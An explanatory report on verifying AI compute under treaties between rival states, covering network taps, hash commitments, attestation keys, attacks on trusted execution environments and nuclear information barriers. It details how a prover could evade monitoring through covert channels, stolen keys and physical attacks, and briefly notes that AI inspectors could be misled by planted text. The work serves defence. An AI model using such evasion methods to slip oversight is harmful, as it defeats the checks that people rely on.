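Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how taps could fit into a complete system. It groups the chips into units that can communicate with the outside only through a tapped link. For inference, a unit could be a few hundred accelerators, such as one row of 400 in the running example. A customer's question to a model on accelerator 4,217 would then pass through the tapped link of that accelerator's unit.

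1. The question enters the row over the tapped link, and the answer leaves the same way, mixed with other customers' traffic, file transfers and staff commands.
2. The tap collects packets into groups and hashes the payloads of each group. It does not detect where a question or an answer begins. It also sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Instead, both parties note when each hash arrives.
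3. The hashes travel to the verifier over a fibre with a splitter, which gives the prover a copy.
4. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match.
5. The prover stores the readable data and writes a manifest, a list of what each hash covers. It might state that hashes 8,401 to 8,460 contain the answer to request 5,512.

An examination follows only if the verifier challenges one of these hashes, perhaps months later. It takes place in a sealed environment, a few racks of computers in the prover's building whose only connections are ones that both parties control.

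1. The verifier picks hash 8,420 at random and sends it into the environment through a data diode.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, the manifest entries and whatever else is needed to repeat the job, including the model's weights.
3. Computers in the environment check the data against the hash, reassemble the question and answer, and run the model again.
4. They test the job against the agreement, for example whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer helped with a forbidden use.
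5. They compare their verdicts. If the verdicts agree, a short answer leaves in a fixed format. If all is well, it could consist of only the challenged hash, and otherwise it could list the hashes of the suspicious data.

The examination can fail in three ways. If the prover cannot produce data that match the hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the prover may have lied or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the computers give conflicting results, in which case no verdict leaves the environment.

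The verifier needs to challenge only a small share of the hashes, because the same sampling formula applies as for re-executed training segments. It can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to anticipate both current and future tests. Judging what an answer was for is much harder than recognising a model. Cankaya suggests that AI models could act as inspectors, but notes that they would have to resist text in the captured data written to mislead them.

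### Two devices on the same signal

The verifier owns the tap in this design, and the tap handles the prover's secrets. Step 4 of the capture first protects the prover, because any message other than the correct hash would fail the comparison. But the tap might also leak information through the exact timing of its light pulses, or through properties of the light that ordinary receivers ignore. The prover therefore passes the signal through its own relay, which converts the light into electrical data and retransmits it as new light on a fixed schedule.

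The prover's relay could change the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after the relay, returns a copy of its output to the verifier's tap, which compares the copy with the hashes it sent. Each party thus uses its own processor to check the other's, and both must trust only parts simple enough to inspect, such as the glass splitters. This avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust, and building such a chip is itself a disputed aim.

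The sealed environment uses the same method on a larger scale. Cankaya recommends at least three computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All receive the same inputs through splitters. Comparing their outputs protects against a flaw in one computer but not against a flaw they all share, so they should have different suppliers, hardware and software.

Running a large model again requires a powerful AI chip, which may be too complex for even its owner to trust. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya proposes a tap that gives this chip only the inputs of the declared job. A small trusted device keeps the declared output and compares it with the chip's output, so a compromised chip cannot simply return the output it was expected to produce.

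### The Secure Gateway Device

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed published design for a north-south tap. Its Secure Gateway Device combines an active tap with passive splitters. The device sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption that protects internet traffic, and everything that enters or leaves passes through it.

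Hashing alone would leave the prover many ways to send hidden messages. For example, the computer that opens a connection can freely choose a port number for it. If it picks port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1, it sends one hidden bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The prover would not normally store the port numbers, so examining the payloads later would not reveal the message.

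The device removes hidden messages with an active warden, a component that overwrites every free field in the headers. Some fields can take a fixed value, but others have to be random, because an attacker who could predict them might hijack a connection. The two parties generate the random numbers together, because either one could hide messages in numbers it chose alone.

1. The prover's device picks 1011, the verifier's picks 0110, and each sends the other a hash of its number. (Real numbers would be much longer.)
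2. Both disclose their numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers by writing 1 wherever the digits differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.

Each party has to commit to its number before it learns the other's, so neither can steer the result. Splitters after the warden let both parties check that it used the agreed values. The warden also keeps a table of the original port numbers so that replies reach the right connection, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule to disrupt messages hidden in their timing.

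The device hashes the payloads of traffic in both directions. The parties choose how many packets go into each hash. Suppose they choose 150, each packet carries one token, and the model sends an answer of 120 tokens followed by one of 70. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. To meet a challenge to that hash, the prover has to supply both jobs.

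Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. The 10,000 accelerators would need about 800 times that. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Other researchers have built a warden from a programmable network switch that works at 100 gigabits a second, but its users have to trust the switch.

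Some related hardware work has begun. Amodo, an engineering firm, writes in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms and publishes its results, including the failures.

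### Encrypted traffic and stored data

Many data centres remove the outer encryption at their edge, so a tap just inside would receive readable traffic. If the prover also encrypts its internal links, the tap can hash the encrypted data. The prover then stores the keys and supplies them to the sealed environment once they are no longer in use. A prover who could choose the keys freely could hide messages in them, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two parties generate the keys together, as they do with the random header values.

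Traffic from a trusted execution environment is harder to handle because the prover does not hold the keys and so cannot decrypt the recorded traffic. Cankaya suggests either leaving the tapped links unencrypted or putting an active tap between the two ends of the encrypted connection. The first option gives up some of the environment's protection, and the second adds complexity and delay. A verifier that wants evidence from both the chips and the cables would have to resolve this conflict before anyone installs the equipment. As of April 2026, Cankaya judged that most frontier AI computing still ran on unencrypted internal links.

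Storage looks like a smaller obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes and a separate hash for every token. Over a year, the verifier would have to keep 200 petabytes (200,000 terabytes) of hashes and the prover 1,260 petabytes of readable data. The prover's data would fill 45,000 hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The running example would need 4,500 drives, costing €2.25 million. Compressing the data, putting several tokens in each packet and hashing several packets together would greatly reduce these amounts. Storing all the traffic between chips is not feasible, which is another reason to sample it.

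Hashing each token separately would also fail to keep the answers secret. If everything else in a packet were predictable, the verifier could hash all the roughly 200,000 tokens a model can produce and match each hash it received to a token. Adding a random number, as in the commitment to a job log, would not help if the verifier's own tap generated the number.

Longer pieces are much harder to guess. Cankaya and colleagues assume a specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. If each token in a sensible sentence has about 1,000 likely successors, the chip could try every sequence of almost seven tokens in that month. They therefore recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing about 100 packets together.

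### Work that stays inside

If the prover trains a model on 500 accelerators for 20 nights and leaves the weights in the data centre, a north-south tap records no sign of the model. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit and say their device is meant to stop the results from leaving. When the prover sends the weights out, the tap will hash them, and the prover will have no declared job to explain the data.

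But the most valuable result of a secret job may be small. An experiment to find out which of two training methods works better, for example, produces a single bit. Cankaya and colleagues say their device cannot completely prevent single bits from being sent out. They recommend combining it with other checks, such as taps on the links between chips and an account of how much computing the declared jobs required.

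Random samples from those links could catch the 500 accelerators while they trained, if the chips exchanged data over optical fibre. Storage taps would help detect a prover who loaded an undeclared model, but not one who secretly used a declared model for extra work.

The verifier could also erase whatever the chips hold by having one of its devices fill all of a unit's memory with random data that the prover cannot compress. The device would then request randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the unit returns them correctly and quickly, it must still hold the data, so it has no room for a hidden model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for a unit's working memory and hours for its solid-state drives. The check works only if the unit cannot fetch the data from another machine. In theory, a reply from elsewhere would arrive slightly later, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration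 that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

Training across several data centres adds a further difficulty, because the chips then exchange data across site boundaries. In a comment on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of the working paper, Cankaya called this a tricky case because the links carry enormous amounts of data and are hard to secure. Cankaya expects future data centres to be large enough that few developers will need to train this way.

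### What the outputs can leak

Because a rerun has to tolerate rounding differences, the prover can hide messages in the model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can hide about 0.1 bits. If the 10,000 accelerators each served a model at 2,000 tokens a second, the answers could carry 2 megabits of hidden data a second. The prover could then send out a one-terabyte model in about 46 days, or in less than three days with 200,000 GPUs.

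Cankaya and colleagues call this by far the largest remaining leak. Their main remedy is to make reruns exact by having the sealed environment use the prover's logs to reproduce the original order of arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this for one small open model, but the program is slow, and nobody has tested it as part of a complete system.

Rerunning a computation cannot reproduce some outgoing data, such as chip temperatures. The parties can fix the format of such data and limit how often they are sent. Cankaya guesses that even with these limits, about 100 bits a second could escape through a north-south tap, but stresses that this figure needs testing against real traffic. That rate would allow 750 characters of text a minute.

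The prover could also convey information by faking breakdowns. If answers can be up to 8,000 tokens long, the point where one breaks off can convey about 13 bits. At a typical rate of hardware failures, the running example would have about five a day, enough to convey some 60 bits, and more failures would look suspicious.

In the sealed environment, the verifier's computer could leak the prover's secrets because it works directly on the prover's weights and customer data. It cannot send this data out in its verdict, because a verdict is released only if it matches those of the other computers. But it could still signal to the verifier by deliberately producing a different verdict, which would block the release. Cankaya counts each such event as a leak of one bit and proposes a limit on these faults, beyond which the parties would investigate.

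Even a low limit on failures allows some leakage. If the verifier makes 256 challenges and its computer may fail once, the choice of which challenge to spoil can convey eight bits. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 32 rounds of 256 challenges. Cankaya leaves open how many failures an agreement should allow.

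## What must be assumed about keys, vendors and physical access?

With attestation, the verifier has to trust a signature made by a chip in the prover's building, using a key that the vendor certified. The verifier must assume that only the chip has the key, that the vendor is honest and competent, and that nobody has tampered with the hardware. In the network tap design, by contrast, each party can rely on its own processor to check the other's.

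### Where a device key comes from

As Gloria Z points out, anyone who has a device's key, or can certify one, can in principle produce valid reports about any software without having the chip. If the prover had copied the CPU key of the server that houses accelerator 4,217, it could train a forbidden model there while a laptop signed reports that the approved logging software was running. The laptop could also sign workload certificates for inference that never happened. The verifier therefore needs to know who has ever been able to copy the key.

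A verifier who relies on Intel's processors has to trust Intel to protect their keys. Morphisms' *Key Derivation*, a third-party guide, describes how a secure offline facility at Intel generates a random secret for each processor and burns it into the fuses. Intel also keeps a copy in a database. When a server later requests a certificate, Intel derives the processor's key from its copy to confirm that the request came from a real Intel CPU. Anyone who copied the database could presumably derive the keys of real processors too, so the verifier also has to trust Intel's staff, its buildings and any government that could demand access.

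Intel says that it removes all traces of a second fused secret, the root seal key, from its systems after burning the key into the chip. It was responding to customers who could not confirm that the key was unknown to Intel, but its statement gives them no way to check.

A device can instead generate its own key and never disclose it, as the test-ban treaty requires of its seismic stations. This leaves no factory database of keys to steal, but the device needs good random numbers. A random-number fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors could lead to predictable keys, and TechSpot reported that AMD expected to finish releasing fixes by January 2026. Signatures made with a predictable key look like any others, so a verifier would not notice the problem from the records.

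Gloria Z thinks the verifier will have to trust somebody about where the keys came from unless designers use something like physically unclonable functions. These circuits derive a secret from tiny manufacturing differences between chips, so the factory does not have to supply one. Somebody would still have to record each chip's public key, and inspectors could do this on delivery.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes identifying a GPU by small differences in its memory timing, without any vendor key. The method is also meant to establish where on the network the GPU is, which NVIDIA's attestation does not do. It could help a verifier determine which chip responded, but it would not replace a measurement of the software.

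### What a stolen key is worth

The damage depends on where the key sits in the certificate chain. The table uses the keys of an H100 and its server.

| Stolen key | What the thief could falsely claim | How to repair the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Session key for one job | Any code, data or output for that job | Reject the job's certificate |
| Attestation key of one GPU | Anything the GPU reports under one firmware version | Install new firmware, which produces a new key, and reject the old version |
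| Fused secret of one GPU | Anything the GPU reports under any firmware version | Revoke the device's certificate and replace the GPU |
| NVIDIA's provisioner key, which certifies devices | Reports from any number of chips that do not exist | Revoke that certificate and certify the genuine chips again |
| NVIDIA's root key | The same, with invented certifiers as well | Replace the root in all checking software and rebuild the chain |

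If the verifier checks device identities, a stolen key is useful for only one device. In the running example, each CPU key covers a server with eight accelerators, or 0.08 per cent of the total, so the prover would need the keys of 63 servers to hide a training run on 500 accelerators. It would not need the GPUs' keys, because a GPU's report does not cover the job. The GPU could send its genuine report as usual while the prover forged a CPU report that misstated which software controlled the GPU. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek said that one of the 2025 attacks described below broke GPU attestation as well as the CPU's protection, because NVIDIA's confidential computing relies on the confidential virtual machine.

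If the verifier accepts any device that the vendor has certified, a single stolen key may be enough to forge evidence. The WhatsApp app originally had this weakness because it did not check that the CPU belonged to Meta.

A stolen root key does far more harm to such a verifier, since the thief could certify any number of fake devices. The vendor would also have to work out which existing certificates were genuine before it could issue new ones, and every genuine device would be suspect in the meantime. A list of device keys recorded on delivery would let the verifier reject the fake devices, but not copies of the keys on the list.

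### Updates, revocation and old records

A firmware update can shut out a thief who has only a key derived for the old version. According to Gu and colleagues, new firmware on the H100 produces a new attestation key. For its processors, Intel similarly issues separate certificates for a platform's different security levels.

The update helps only if the verifier rejects the old version. For one recent flaw, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the version number that a repaired server shows in its attestation report, so a verifier can reject servers with a lower number. An update does not help if the thief has the fused secret, because the thief can calculate the new key from the secret and the new firmware. The vendor then has to revoke the device's certificate.

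Revoking a stolen key takes time. Intel issues the certificates for its processors and the lists of revoked certificates. Verifiers usually keep local copies of these lists, and according to Intel a copy expires 30 days after download. A verifier that waited until then to download a new list could accept a revoked key for up to a month. In that time, 500 accelerators could do 360,000 accelerator-hours of hidden work. The verifier can shorten this delay by downloading the list every day, but the vendor cannot revoke a key until somebody discovers that it was stolen. That may take years, because the original chip keeps working normally after somebody copies its key.

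The owner of an honest server also needs a way to restore trust in it. After one of the 2025 attacks, Elod asked on Intel's forum, in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, which recovery methods Intel supports if a platform's certification key leaks, what steps they involve and how long they take. A treaty should settle these questions in advance, because a prover might otherwise keep a suspect server running for months while the parties argued over the procedure.

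Revocation also leaves doubt about old records, because it does not establish when the thief copied the key. A thief can write any date in a forged record. A record that the verifier received on 3 March and kept remains good evidence if the theft happened later, because nobody can have forged it after that day. If the verifier cannot date the theft, every record the device signed is in doubt.

A newly disclosed flaw can cast doubt on records signed before the disclosure. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) says that someone with physical access might have been able to run their own code on the security processor, which signs attestation reports. AMD published the notice in August 2026, nine months after it released the first fixes in November 2025. A verifier would then have to reconsider the records that each server signed before its update. It could still support some of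 them with evidence that does not depend on the CPU's key, such as a re-execution of the job, meter readings or hashes from a network tap.

### A vendor that answers to one government

A dishonest vendor could certify a key for a chip that does not exist, sign firmware that reports false measurements, or leave in a flaw that only its allies know about. A prover with the vendor's help could then falsely claim to have run software that the agreement allows. If the vendor instead favoured the verifier, it could help extract the prover's secrets or make an honest prover fail its checks.

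AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies. A Chinese inspectorate checking an American data centre would have to consider whether the US government had obtained keys from them. A Chinese operator under American inspection might worry about a backdoor. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors headquartered in the same country would probably be unacceptable in a treaty. Apple requires two roots of trust from independent vendors, which protects against a mistake or theft at one of them but would help less against a government with power over both.

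American allies face a milder form of the problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that supporters promote confidential computing as a key technology for European clouds meant to be independent of foreign control. It adds that better connection protocols do not settle whether customers can trust the hardware maker.

Outsiders can look for backdoors and flaws only where the vendor lets them. Google's engineers reviewed Intel's TDX with Intel's help over five months in 2025. They found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, and Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, according to Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature*. This is a good argument for such reviews, but even Google did not have the source code of one component, MCHECK, according to its report. The review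 also excluded attacks that reveal a virtual machine's patterns of memory access.

A vendor can also withdraw a protection from hardware that a customer already owns, even after a verifier has come to depend on it. The Next Web's *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* reports that AMD disabled memory encryption on its consumer (not server) processors through a firmware update without telling users. The chips can still encrypt memory, but AMD now reserves the feature for its professional models.

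Intel has announced a more orderly withdrawal of SGX, its older kind of TEE. It will end SGX after its next generation of server processors and support existing SGX systems into the early 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. This also matters to users of the newer TDX, which used SGX to produce its attestation reports, according to slides from Intel (2024). Intel plans improved attestation for TDX but has not given a date. A treaty meant to last 20 years would need some commitment from the vendor about updates and certificates.

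### What an independent checker changes

Some services now independently check workloads running in the cloud. DigiCert, a company that issues website certificates, has worked with Google Cloud on one for Google's data centres. Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* says the service is meant to complement the cloud provider's own attestation. Customers who use it do not have to rely on Google to tell them whether a check succeeded.

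A second checker can also compensate for faults in the vendor's software. In August 2026, Intel (2026) disclosed that its library for checking attestation reports could return too little detail for customers to judge whether a platform was secure. A verifier that compared the library's results with those of a separately written checker would have been more likely to notice the missing detail.

The independent service removes the need to trust the cloud company's appraisal, but it receives the same evidence as everyone else. If the prover signs a report with a copied Intel key, the signature is valid and an honest checker will probably accept it. The checker also can't see inside a closed chip or tell whether somebody has opened the server. The same assumptions about keys, chip design and physical access are therefore still needed.

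### Protections that stop at the case

Server TEEs are designed to protect a customer's virtual machine from other software on the same computer. Google's review describes the main threat to TDX as a malicious or compromised host, including its hypervisor, operating system and start-up firmware. An administrator can attack any of these without opening the server, but a prover that owns the building can also open it.

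In 2025, researchers used this access in two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, that defeated memory protection on servers with older DDR4 memory. Both attacks could expose the keys that sign Intel's SGX attestation reports. The equipment cost roughly $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

Intel replied that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against attackers with physical access, and does not protect against altered or replayed data. Intel considered the attacks out of scope and did not plan to list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended a stronger encryption mode on newer processors, which can add some protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

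The third attack, TEE.fail, extended this work to servers with the newer DDR5 memory, including those that run Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The attacker needs inexpensive equipment, access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists server processors from the fourth generation of Xeon to Xeon 6 and says Intel's position has not changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and AMD does not plan a fix. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about a method that might let someone with access to the motherboard read and alter protected data.

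A later attack, DDRop, requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device that costs less than $200. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that on Intel TDX the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and could forge attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. A simple software patch is not feasible, and both vendors again said the attack was outside their threat models. AMD has, however, fixed at least one flaw that it considered out of scope, the security-processor flaw it disclosed in August 2026.

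Security experts disagree about whether the vendors' answer is good enough. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. The vendors can reply that their technical documents exclude protection against it, but buyers may not read those documents, and some product descriptions promise more. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a guide, repeats one company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access", which Intel's and AMD's own statements contradict. This disagreement matters little to a treaty verifier, because the prover has the physical access that the vendors exclude.

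Side channels can reveal secrets through effects such as timing, even if nobody opens the server. Researchers from two institutes and Google reported in 2026 that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from virtual machines protected by TDX. In response, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the TEE can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and out of scope for AMD's own TEE. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a similar study of SEV-SNP, cites new protections in AMD's Zen 5 processors.

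These leaks mainly threaten privacy, but if the logging software handled its session key carelessly, the prover might use them to infer the key and sign false workload certificates. A verifier that reviews the software should therefore check that it follows the vendors' guidance.

Restricting physical access does not stop attacks by administrators. AMD (2026) lists a flaw that could let someone with administrator rights undermine the integrity of a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP, and the prover has those rights on every server. An update can usually fix such flaws, so the verifier's main defence is to insist on recent firmware.

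### Locked cages, cameras and inspections

The usual reply to the physical attacks is that data centres lock their servers in cages and film the aisles. Intel adds that a platform's owner can identify the platform's certificates during attestation, to show that it controls the machine and how the machine is protected. A customer can then be fairly sure that a job is running in the cloud company's building rather than on a processor in an attacker's workshop.

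This is enough for most customers, because the cloud company wants to keep their business and has its own reasons to stop a dishonest technician.

When the suspect is the company or the state, it employs the guards and owns the cameras, so it can turn a camera away or pass off an attack as maintenance. Schneier's post describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so even a short gap in the recording could be enough to hide it. A list of the prover's platforms would not help, because the machines on the list are the ones under suspicion. Gloria Z expects a state to have further advantages, such as large intelligence services and influence over vendors, and regards extracting keys through physical access as one of the easier options in a treaty setting.

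The verifier could install its own cameras and seals, as the IAEA does in nuclear plants. Ansari argues that the hardware should reveal tampering but need not resist it absolutely. Petrie and Aarne consider revealing tampering sufficient for verification if tampering with many devices could not go undetected.

Inspectors are more likely to find a broken seal if the prover has to open more servers. In the running example, if the prover had opened 63 of its 1,250 servers and inspectors examined 50 at random, they would have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one broken seal. If one stolen key were enough, and the prover had opened only one server, the chance would be 4 per cent. Checking device identities therefore makes the seals more useful, because it forces the prover to tamper with many more machines. These figures assume that the prover cannot open a seal and restore it.

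Technicians sometimes have to open servers to repair them. At the failure rate assumed for the network tap, the 10,000 accelerators would have about five hardware failures a day, or more than 1,800 a year. An inspector would have to watch each repair that involved opening a server, or at least examine the server before it went back into use.

The prover may also have copied the servers' keys before the first inspector arrived, since it may have owned the servers for years before the agreement. A seal fitted afterwards would not reveal this. To rule it out, the parties would need new chips that they had watched since manufacture, or a way to give existing chips new secrets that do not depend on the old ones. Otherwise, the verifier should give more weight to evidence that does not depend on the original keys.

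Meters and network taps also contain chips that someone could attack. The tap designs use an FPGA, and AMD, which makes FPGAs, has taken a similar position on physical attacks. After a researcher partly recovered the protected configuration of an older AMD model in 2026, the company said this kind of access was outside its threat model and advised customers at high risk to consider protective enclosures. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that AMD has since announced related chips with built-in sensors that detect physical attacks, for uses including data-centre networking. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof.

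The table lists the assumptions behind each evidence source. A silent failure is one in which the records still look valid.

| Evidence source | Who holds the key | What must be guarded | What fails silently | What fails visibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a chip | The chip; the vendor certifies it and may be able to derive it | The chip from manufacture onwards, and the vendor's signing keys | A copied device key, or a flaw in approved firmware | Unapproved firmware, a revoked certificate or an old nonce |
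| Trusted execution environment | The CPU holds the attestation key; the measured software holds a session key for each job | The server's case and memory, and the minimum firmware version | An extracted key, a side channel or an input that nothing measured | A changed launch measurement or outdated firmware |
| Signed meter | The meter, which should generate the key itself | The case, the current rings and all the supply cables | A bypass cable, a moved ring or a wrong scale factor | An open case, a missing sequence number or an altered record |
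| Power sensor, such as a current probe | The probe has no key; the verifier's recorder can sign the readings | The probe, its cable to the recorder and the reference recordings | A weakened signal or a contaminated reference | A lost signal, or a conflict with another meter |
| Network tap | No key is needed on a guarded fibre; otherwise the verifier's device holds one | Every route around the tap, and the fibre to the verifier | An untapped link, or messages hidden in permitted traffic | Missing hashes, or stored data that do not match them |

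## Can rivals rely on the same device?

A treaty between rival states may need a device that examines the prover's secrets and reports a result to the verifier. The verifier will worry that the prover has rigged the device to pass everything, and the prover will worry that the device sends out the secrets along with the result. If either state builds the device, the other will suspect a hidden function. If they buy it from a third country, they will suspect the seller instead. Arms-control researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear warheads since the late 1980s.

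### What warhead inspectors tried

Suppose a treaty obliges a state to dismantle 100 warheads, and inspectors want to be sure that the containers they are shown hold real warheads. They could check with a radiation detector, but its readings would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) describes the usual proposal, an information barrier, which is a set of technology and procedures that keeps the host's classified information from the inspectors but still assures them that the assessment is accurate. Typically, a closed box processes the detector's data and shows only "pass" or "fail".

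Both sides have to examine the device. The host checks that it cannot leak secrets (certification), and the inspectors check that it reports a true measurement (authentication). *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden functions in the software or electronics could leak secrets to the inspectors or clear fake warheads. The two examinations also conflict. Inspectors may want to take the device apart after a measurement, but by then it has processed secret data, so the host has a reason to refuse.

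Some designs check a few agreed properties. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* describes a method that Russia, the United States and the IAEA developed to check whether plutonium is present, which isotopes it contains, and how much there is. Other designs compare each item with a template, which is a recording from a warhead that inspectors saw taken at random from a deployed missile.

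Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the main prototypes of these radiation measurement systems. Most of the designers had praised simplicity, but few had achieved it. One American system used five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. A British and Norwegian project came closer, using a small 8-bit processor and publishing its software and circuit diagrams. But Kütt and Glaser concluded that in thirty years nobody had demonstrated a system that a host would allow near a classified item and inspectors would also trust.

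Sandia tried to provide a common component, a "trusted processor" for information barriers, and VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, evaluated it. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reports that VNIITF was by then developing its own. The two laboratories cooperated closely enough to write that paper together, but VNIITF did not simply adopt the American design after evaluating it.

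Researchers are still working on this problem. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) proposes supplying a barrier's hardware and firmware separately. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control* (Negus, Goss and colleagues, 2024) explores a software alternative, because barriers typically need custom hardware and restrict how and where the data can be processed. Treaties between Washington and Moscow have limited missiles and bombers but left the dismantling of warheads unverified, partly because it is hard for rivals to rely on the same device.

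### Why a chip is hard to clear

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Testing may not find it, because the trojan can stay inactive until it receives a particular input. If that input is one 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all, and searching for a 128-bit number would be infeasible.

Looking inside the chip is also difficult. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, point out that the chips in an information barrier probably contain millions of components about 50 nanometres across, much smaller than X-ray imaging can resolve. Inspectors can cut a chip open and examine it under a stronger microscope, but that destroys the chip, so they can check only a sample and must infer that the others are the same. If 1 per cent of the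 chips in a large batch contained a trojan, inspectors who destroyed 50 at random would have about a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they recognised it.

Rivals might not be able to rely on the same device, because its chip could contain a hidden trojan. Manufacturers add traces of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how each region conducts electricity, and researchers have built trojans by changing only the dopants. Cankaya notes in the working paper on low-trust verification that such a trojan adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope is unlikely to reveal it. The trojan could weaken the device's random-number generator and so make its keys predictable.

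### Old chips and simple circuits

Kütt and Glaser responded by basing an information barrier on an Apple IIe computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s, when a designer could hardly have added a backdoor to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had planned yet. The processor has 4,237 transistors, whereas an H100 has about 19 million times as many. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, drawn its complete circuit and built working replicas.

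The computer sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 bins. For each bin it compares the measured count *M* with the template's count *T*, and adds up the differences:

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*.

For example, if a template has counts of 400 and 100 in two bins and a measurement has 380 and 120, the total is 20²/400 + 20²/100 = 5. The box fails an item if the total exceeds an agreed threshold. In 150 measurements of each, the prototype clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, though these were laboratory sources, not warheads. A measurement takes two to three minutes. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would need to confirm that a particular chip was old or matched the known circuit, which Kütt and Glaser left for later work.

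The barrier designed by Kowitt and colleagues uses no processors. It has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray, test or cut open. It measures neutrons that have passed through the object. Faster neutrons arrive first, so the arrival time gives the energy, and each isotope absorbs neutrons at particular energies. The circuit lets signals through only during time windows the parties have agreed on, and it shows the count on a row of lights. The host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil keeps inspectors from working out the object's design from the counts, but they can still compare two objects measured behind the same foil.

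In tests, the circuit distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium, standing in for a genuine warhead, from plates of depleted uranium, standing in for a fake. The detector's raw signal passes through only 15 parts, so the host can concentrate on those. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still substitute a malicious part during manufacture or shipping. They also have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the cables or the power supply.

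This kind of simplicity is hard to achieve for AI. The 10,000 accelerators in the running example would send about 30 gigabits a second out of the building. To keep up, a 6502 running at its usual speed would have to process 3,750 bytes in each clock cycle, and it handles one byte at a time. Rivals who want to check AI computation therefore need fast, complex chips somewhere in the system. They can try to make a chip that both sides trust, or they can design the system so that neither side has to trust the other's chip.

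### A guarantee processor beside the accelerator

The best-developed plan for a jointly trusted device is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof case with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Ideally, all data entering or leaving the AI chips would pass through the guarantee processor, which could read, encrypt, sign or block it. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records and certify, for example, that a model's training stayed below an agreed number of operations, without disclosing the actual number.

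A guarantee processor would be much slower than the accelerator, so it would check only a sample of the accelerator's operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as fast as one of the 192 main computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the whole. The accelerator's software would declare each operation, and the guarantee processor would repeat a few and compare the results. This would happen inside the case, so no inspector would need to see the model.

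The states could change the rules later by signing an update together. For example, five states could agree that any four of them can approve new rules.

1. The states publish the new code and review it.
2. Four of them sign it.
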